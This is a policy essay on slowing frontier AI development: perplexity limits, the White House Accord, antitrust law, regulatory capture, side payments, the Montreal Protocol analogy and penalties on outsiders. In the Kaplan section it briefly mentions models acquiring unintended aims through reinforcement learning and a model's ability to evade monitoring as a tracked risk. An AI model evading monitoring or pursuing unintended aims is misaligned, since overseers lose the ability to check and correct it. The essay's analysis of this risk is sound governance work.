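Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable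 to that of its own risk assessment teams.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

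Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on agreement among the laboratories. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

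In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this principle a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could be demanding. But a company bound by the limit would gain from declaring its safeguards sufficient, so how much the proposal restrains companies depends on who judges the safeguards and what they measure.

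### Perplexity and the search for a yardstick

A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower numbers mean better predictions. A model that on average gives the right next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 here. They measure it after pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a vast amount of text.

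Developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Agreeing on a definite limit may also be valuable in itself. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster.

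In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing good code. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's older models. The capability scores below combine many tests and come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica.

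| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

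Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model weaker. Suppose the rules forbid a perplexity below 8 and a model scores 7. Its developer could raise the score to 8 by cutting the probability the model gives to one unimportant word, which accounts for 1% of the text, by a factor of about 630,000. The model would be almost as useful as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity.

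An auditor would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes would be harder to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into pieces or to train its model to predict several words at once. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. The auditors would also need a common set of test texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company now measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable.

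Even if companies honestly followed a limit on pretraining, they could still discover better methods and save them for later. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to a rival. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it would give people more time and later rules could build on it, but they would prefer one that also restricted saving up unused methods.

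Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these are harder to game, but honest companies would have more to disagree about, especially the research speedup, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

### The White House Accord

Leading American companies made only one joint commitment to the government in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

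| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has an internal safety team and an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

The White House announced these dates, and Reuters reported them on 3 December. Under this schedule, the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, because the accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls it "morally binding", although it leaves room for later legislation. The Federal Trade Commission might charge a company with deception for falsely telling customers it had complied, but that would punish the false statement rather than the missing safeguard.

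The accord also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's auditors could still help with a later agreement on pace, since they would already be inside the companies and know their systems.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law is designed to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits, and anyone harmed by it can sue for triple damages. A joint promise not to train stronger models could count as such an agreement.

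Good intentions may not protect firms from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided to favour it. AI companies that said racing endangered the public would be making a similar argument. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect them either. The Court rejected that defence in 1940, in a case against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices.

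European law is just as direct, since Article 101 of the EU treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safer product, AI companies would be holding back a more dangerous one. But the case established that rivals can break the law by restricting innovation, even if they never discuss prices.

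Article 101 allows an exemption if an agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A shared safety test might qualify, especially if each company remained free to decide what to build. An agreement to halt all stronger models would be less likely to meet the last condition.

Both systems leave companies free to publish safety research, develop testing standards openly and decide on their own to slow down. American law also protects joint petitions for legislation, such as the July letter. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as having laboratories individually adopt common limits. That is legally safer than signing a contract, but a court could still find an agreement if executives had privately assured one another that they would all do it.

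No general antitrust exemption covers a joint slowdown, although some policy writers have suggested a narrow one for safety cooperation. American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Officials have used it mainly to increase supplies of essential goods, and it is uncertain whether it could cover a slowdown.

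Amodei's five principles do not include an exemption, but a law that imposed limits directly would largely remove the need for one, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. A Californian bill introduced on 8 December would do this. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin in April 2027. The largest developers could use only a certain share of their compute for frontier research, and would have to wait a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

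### Are the leaders trying to shut out their rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Ben Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen have complained more generally that large companies use their influence over government to block start-ups. Their firm invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in the matter too. The writer Cory Doctorow, a longstanding critic of the big technology companies, has argued that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow will protect those companies, and that alarming claims about AI's power serve as advertising for the companies that sell it.

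A licence with a fixed cost can favour large developers. If it costs every developer $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety. It might also sincerely believe in the danger, and its staff might be unable to say which motive mattered more. The design of the rule and the company's conduct are better evidence of its motives than its statements.

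| Evidence | Suggests capture | Suggests sincere restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Small developers bear the same fixed costs as large ones | The heaviest duties fall on the leaders |
| Who measures | The company picks a test on which it does well | An outside body picks the test |
| Position in the race | The company's support ends when it falls behind | Its support continues |
| Conduct before there is a law | It waits for others to be bound | It accepts costly limits that outsiders can check |

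By these standards, the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would probably want the opposite on both points. Anthropic gave evaluators access before any law required it, but it dropped its most demanding promise in February. According to Willison, it also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. A crackdown could be a reasonable defence against theft or misuse, but it would also hold back developers trying to catch up. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models.

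OpenAI's public proposals conflict with its executives' politics. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the company's new ideas on audits and incident reports were a real improvement. Calvin also pointed out that OpenAI executives were behind Leading the Future, the political network that favours light regulation. Altman and Brockman's proposal would be much more convincing if that network backed a bill to impose the limits they describe.

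The Californian bill avoids one common form of capture because it applies only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most start-ups would be exempt, and some could catch up while the bill held the leaders back. Sacks's charge would be stronger against a system that required every newcomer to get a licence.

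### Competitors abroad

An agreement among American companies would not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or the Chinese government. If American companies waited 90 days before using each new generation of models to help build the next, and Chinese companies did not slow down, a seven-month lead would shrink by three months per generation and disappear during the third. If Chinese companies got half of their progress by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last into the fifth. Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has an advantage and other ways to restrain China, including tighter chip controls. The calculation suggests that it could do so for a while, but not indefinitely.

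A domestic slowdown can remove the pressure that American companies put on each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another in capability than most of them are to their Chinese rivals, so much of their rush comes from domestic competition. If they agreed to wait, or Congress made them, each could use some of the US lead over China for safety work without falling behind the other two.

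Firms could also test the methods a treaty would need. If embedded evaluators, shared tests and records of compute worked among companies that distrust one another, American and Chinese negotiators would have evidence about what these methods detect and miss. But China would still want to check American companies for itself.

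## Can those who would lose from an agreement be paid to accept it?

A side payment is money, technology or access given to an actor in return for accepting an agreement. It can work only if the winners gain more in total than the losers lose and the losers believe the payment will arrive.

In the invented payoffs used earlier, an agreement cost the chip supplier 3 and brought the leader and follower 7 between them, so they can afford to compensate it. Suppose the leader pays 2 and the follower pays 1.5:

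| Invented payoffs | Race | Agreement | Agreement with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Follower | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Chip supplier | 5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 16 |

With three such suppliers, the total payment needed for their consent rises to 9. The leader and follower can still offer only 7, so no payments among these parties can leave everyone better off. A deal would then need other payers, such as governments elsewhere, which could cover the difference if their taxpayers valued the lower risk of catastrophe at more than 2.

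The same reasoning applies between states. In Roussel and colleagues' uneven contest, the leader would gain enough from a mutual pause to compensate the follower.

### Why an affordable deal can still fail

The payers may stop paying. Once a supplier has closed its production lines, it has lost its bargaining power, and further payments depend on the payers' goodwill. Only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023 (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025). Companies' promises can be just as unreliable. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its nonprofit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

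The recipient may also take the money and cheat. Paying only after inspectors confirm compliance would prevent this, but the recipient would then bear the loss if the payers defaulted. Small steps reduce the danger for both sides. If a neutral bank released the supplier's 3.5 in seven instalments, each after the supplier had closed another seventh of its capacity, neither side would have much at stake at any one time. For this reason, *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade AI benefits for cooperation, recommends holding money in escrow and moving in phased, reversible steps.

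Payment can also reward threats. If governments compensate whoever would lose from an agreement, companies have a reason to exaggerate their losses, or to build something harmful so that somebody will pay them to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon markets, factories making a refrigerant could earn credits for destroying a by-product, the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, while the credits were worth about €4.7 billion. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants increased their output of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. The usual defence is to compensate only for capacity that existed before negotiations began.

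### Why the last haven costs the most

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) shows that the order of payments can determine whether a buyout is affordable. In the paper's model, two tax havens compete for a high-tax country's investors by charging a fee lower than the country's tax, and the country offers to pay them to close.

Suppose investors own $100 billion and the highest possible tax or fee is 10%. $50 billion never leaves home, $20 billion will move only to the larger haven, $10 billion will move only to the smaller one, and $20 billion will move to whichever haven charges less. While both havens are open, competition for that last $20 billion keeps fees down, and the model gives expected incomes of $2 billion for the larger haven and $1.5 billion for the smaller. If one closes, the other can charge the full 10% to everyone still willing to move.

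| How the country buys them out | Larger haven's price | Smaller haven's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint offer, void unless both accept | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Larger haven first | $2 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Smaller haven first | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

If the country values a dollar of tax revenue as much as two dollars in private hands, because its other taxes do economic damage, it should pay at most $4.25 billion. The joint offer is then worth making, but buying out the havens one at a time is not. Closing only one haven would leave the country worse off than closing neither, because the remaining haven would take more from the country's investors in higher fees.

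Both havens may turn down a joint offer that is good for them, because a haven that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest adding a very small payment for a haven that accepts when the other does not.

In practice, rich countries dealt with the havens piecemeal. Between 2000 and the London summit of 2009, they signed only about 100 agreements to exchange tax information with financial centres, most of them with smaller havens. In the model, dealing with smaller havens first is more expensive.

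Compute havens could present the same problem. In the earlier example, ten countries shared $10 billion a year of unregulated business, and customers moved to whichever countries remained open. If governments bought the havens out one by one, and each asked only for the revenue it was then earning, the first would ask for $1 billion a year and the last for $10 billion, for a total of about $29 billion a year. A joint offer to all ten could cost $10 billion a year. Paying havens may be unnecessary where the parties to the agreement can cut off the havens' chip supply.

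### Paying a rival in technology

Money has a particular weakness as compensation when the recipient is a competitor in the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares giving a lagging state cash with giving it knowledge. In its model, two states are working towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives whichever state reaches it first a lasting advantage. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough requires.

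Under a sharing agreement, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the follower keeps improving and the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts research, both race from then on. If both keep to the agreement, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets tested technology without paying for the research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting.

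A follower that accepts cash instead of sharing in the leader's discoveries falls further behind with each one. The leader then has less to fear from a race, and may eventually do better by ending the payments. The follower expects this, so it will race while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, never begins to pay. Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. Stafford and Trager find that sharing succeeds where cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Under other conditions, only cash works.

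In one of their examples, the deal is possible at exactly one distance:

| Follower's distance behind, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Prefers to race | Race |

A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the follower is three or more discoveries behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

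The gap has this upper limit only when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep a follower researching even with no hope of winning. If discoveries are worth less, a distant follower either drops out on its own or accepts a deal that the leader is willing to keep. If they are worth much more, no agreement is possible at any gap. The size of the prize also matters. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per round, the follower would stop at any distance, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

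The agreement can sometimes survive without inspections. A follower that researches in secret still has to pay for the work and risks an accident that would expose it, so secret research may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is remote. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck could leave an honest leader with no discovery to share, and the follower could not tell this from cheating.

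Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without the bomb. Many of those states objected to being kept permanently inferior, and the text that the UN General Assembly approved in 1968 also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. At least 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also contributed to this restraint. Their draft also cites evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

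The larger difficulty for AI is that the deal in this model removes the leader's competitor but lets the leader continue to transformative AI without slowing down. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A sharing deal would therefore also have to limit the leader.

### The treaty that paid its opponents

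In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's supply, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but the industry insisted that the theory was unproven. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against further regulation. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes at about the same time, as new rules seemed less likely.

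British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the following year DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

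The evidence and DuPont's public promise probably both mattered. The company also had reason to fear that the United States would regulate alone and leave foreign producers free to expand. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity too, because a worldwide ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to supply. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so the risk was small.

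The American government had an unusually easy decision. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even acting alone would have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

China and India, which used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators, did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply and held half the seats on the fund's executive committee.

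The fund's design dealt with some of the usual problems of side payments. It paid for particular conversions instead of giving lump sums. In 1995 its committee refused to pay for converting factories built after July of that year, which removed one reason to build them. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production over about a decade, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts.

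The treaty also penalized countries that stayed outside it. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Such restrictions reduce the payment needed to bring an actor into an agreement. If they lowered the chip supplier's payoff outside an agreement from 5 to 4, it would accept a payment of 2 instead of 3.

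Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals they set out to control, though some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and a year later other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where production had supposedly ended. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

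### Where the comparison with AI fails

The ozone treaty could withstand six years of hidden CFC production with only a modest delay to the ozone layer's recovery, but six years of hidden frontier AI development could make a rival impossible to catch. Also, no government expected CFCs to help it win a war, and CFC production leaves traces in the air that scientists in other countries can measure without permission. A training run leaves no such traces.

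Compensation under an AI agreement could also require far more money than the Multilateral Fund, which has received about $5 billion in more than three decades. If an agreement kept Nvidia's profit a third below its latest quarterly level, compensating its shareholders in full would cost about $87 billion a year. Few governments could justify to voters paying that much, especially to shareholders of one of the world's richest companies.

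Substitutes are the part of the ozone agreement that would be hardest to repeat for AI. A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, but a government that wants the most capable AI will not find a safe product that gives it the same power. A chip supplier might still be in a position like DuPont's. If a treaty required chips with sealed monitoring devices, owners would have to replace or refit millions of older chips, and Nvidia could sell the replacements. Those sales might win Nvidia's support for a treaty that allowed large data centres under inspection, but they would not make up for its losses under a treaty that left little use for such centres.

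### Paying with AI

Benefit sharing means widening international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Many of its supporters want to reduce poverty or dependence on foreign technology, but Dennis and colleagues also consider offering benefits in return for joining a safety agreement. They discuss sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished models, and revenue. These options differ in how easily the giver can take them back and how far they spread the capability the agreement is meant to control.

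| Payment | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread the controlled capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It can stop future payments | Only if the recipient spends the money on AI |
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, at once | Partly, through misuse or training on the model's output |
| Rented compute | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the provider restricts what runs on it |
| Chips | No, once delivered | Yes, unless the chips enforce limits |
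| Model weights | No | Yes, permanently |

The payments that are safest for the giver, such as access it can withdraw, tend to reassure the recipient least. In summer 2026 the United States briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Even if that was a good reason, a government that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for access would have learned how quickly it could lose it.

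Offering compute in exchange for restraint is risky because the recipient could use it to train a model that exceeds the agreement's limits. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a $10 million grant buys five million hours. At half capacity, those hours provide about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the Scher draft's ceiling for a training run. Providers could restrict recipients to running approved models, but they would have to monitor that use, and recipients might object for the same reasons that states object to inspectors. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can narrow the capability gap and tempt a follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations old, or narrow ones built for tasks such as health care, which would be less dangerous but also less attractive to recipients.

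Safety research may be easier to share. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed before the September talks that the two countries find a way to share AI research. The risk of sharing depends on the subject, since some safety work also makes models more capable or reveals secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification methods and shared protocols as promising areas. Progress there would benefit both parties by helping them check an agreement, but it would hardly compensate anyone for giving up a frontier programme.

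An offer does little to persuade a country that can get the same thing elsewhere. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China was offering AI to developing countries while the G7 group of rich democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. Countries that both sides are courting can get these benefits without accepting any limits. An agreement between the United States and China would have to replace those offers or make them conditional on joining.

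Offering benefits only to states that sign raises a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors everywhere build on knowledge humanity accumulated together. If this is right, a rich state that withholds medical AI until a poor one signs a treaty is bargaining with something it already owes. Governments could avoid this by providing AI for essential uses unconditionally and attaching conditions only to other benefits.

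The United States has so far done little to offer China concessions in exchange for restraint. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and others sell China advanced chips in exchange for 25% of the revenue. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, objected in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that this would strengthen China's military. It also noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some of the approved chips, so the concession may have been worth less to China than Americans assumed. Washington asked for money when it could have asked for a limit on AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to deny China chips.

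Offering China revenue and access will not be enough if its main objection is to coming second. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Sharing power changes the balance between giver and recipient, for example by giving the recipient a say over the most advanced models. The paper argues that China might need a share of power before it would stop its own frontier work, because a leader with a decisive advantage could break nearly any promise without suffering much for it.

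A joint laboratory would be one way to share power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe several proposals under which only an international institution could train models above a certain size. A follower that closed its own programme would have a place in the joint one, and the leader would give up some control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists joint decisions and shared access among the main drawbacks for Washington of a joint project, even one with its allies. If decisions required consensus, each member would have a veto. Giving China a veto would make the offer of shared power credible, but Washington might refuse to make the offer for that reason.

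## What can members do about states and firms that stay outside?

An agreement that slows its members down makes it more rewarding to stay outside. A company in a non-member state could hire the researchers and attract the investors that members' companies no longer needed, and it could catch up more easily because the most advanced AI would have almost stopped improving. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted alone, another developer would catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would then have to let it overtake them or start racing again. A government that foresees this choice may decide not to sign.

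### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

Environmental treaties have a similar problem, because a country that does nothing about pollution still benefits when others cut theirs. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what such treaties can achieve when nobody can force countries to join or comply.

In a simplified example, ten identical countries each choose how much restraint to exercise. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, and a country that exercises *r* units loses *r*²/2 by doing so. Acting alone, a country stops at one unit, because it would lose more than it gained by going further. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so three members would each exercise three units, and ten would each exercise ten.

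| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no agreement, each of the ten countries gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but any one of them could then get 81.5 by leaving. The largest agreement that holds has three members, who are only slightly better off than they would be without it.

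Barrett used two models. One determines a treaty's membership, its terms and outsiders' behaviour together. The other lets countries punish cheats over many rounds, but only with punishments they would not prefer to call off and start afresh. Both predict that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than having no treaty. A later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that the largest workable membership depends on the problem, and can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. However, cooperation among all 200 or so countries lasts only when they have little to gain from it.

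Other economists doubt that the result is so general. Karp and Simon (2012) point out that it came from particular examples, and identify conditions under which a large coalition can hold even when the gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that a coalition can start small and grow. They also find a trade-off between narrow agreements that are demanding and last longer, and broad ones that require little and end sooner.

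Frontier AI is easier to control by agreement than climate change in one respect, because very few countries can build it. If only three could, an agreement among those three would cover every country that mattered. But in the example, an outsider only reduces the total amount of restraint, whereas one reckless AI developer might cause a disaster by itself. An outsider that believed this would have a reason to hold back, because its own project could destroy the safety it gets from the members' restraint. The hardest outsiders to bring in are therefore likely to be those that doubt the danger or think they can stop just short of it.

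### A tariff on outsiders

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. When he simulated the choices of 15 regions, no club held together without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

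The table above shows the same pattern. A penalty of just over 1.5 on outsiders would keep a fourth country in, but keeping all ten in would take more than 31.5, because each member of a larger agreement has to do much more. A treaty that halts frontier AI would therefore need a heavier penalty than one that requires safety tests.

Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. A large importer can gain from a modest tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there. Members of a climate club would therefore have a selfish reason to impose the tariffs they threaten. That advantage can disappear if outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs.

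### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not firms, for their oversight of AI. A certified country might license large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. A firm that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in the member states.

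Civil aviation already works partly this way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out airlines from countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues also cite evidence that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

The members' own consumers and businesses would pay for an import ban. They would hardly notice a ban on a small country with ordinary products, but if the outsider had the best coding model in the world, companies would lobby for exemptions. The ban would also be difficult to police, because inspectors can easily see an aircraft land at an airport but cannot tell from a finished car which AI model helped to design it.

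The organisation could keep members from ignoring violations by making enforcement a condition of certification. Suppose a small member's AI trade with the other members is worth 10, including 6 from one large market, while trade with an uncertified country would be worth 2. The small member enforces the ban because it would lose 10 to gain 2 if it didn't. But if the large market leaves, the small member would have to give up trade worth 8 to keep trade worth 4, so it leaves too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off this kind of cascade.

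The proposal covers only civilian AI. A government that wanted a powerful model for its own armed forces, and had no plans to export it, would have much less to fear from an import ban.

### Withholding chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that control the chip supply chain would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that had not accepted international safeguards on frontier AI. This would put pressure on outsiders before they had built anything, and would cut off compute havens.

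In 2024 the key companies in the chip supply chain were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps had only one to three producers. A haven could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because each new generation makes the previous one less competitive.

Chip companies would bear the direct cost of denying chips to outsiders. They would lose almost nothing by refusing a small haven. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year, so a country that buys $1 billion worth accounts for about 0.2% of the total. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell those chips to another buyer. Refusing the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia would cost more, and Belfield expects that they might resent the conditions. Chip denial also cannot discipline the United States, which controls much of the supply.

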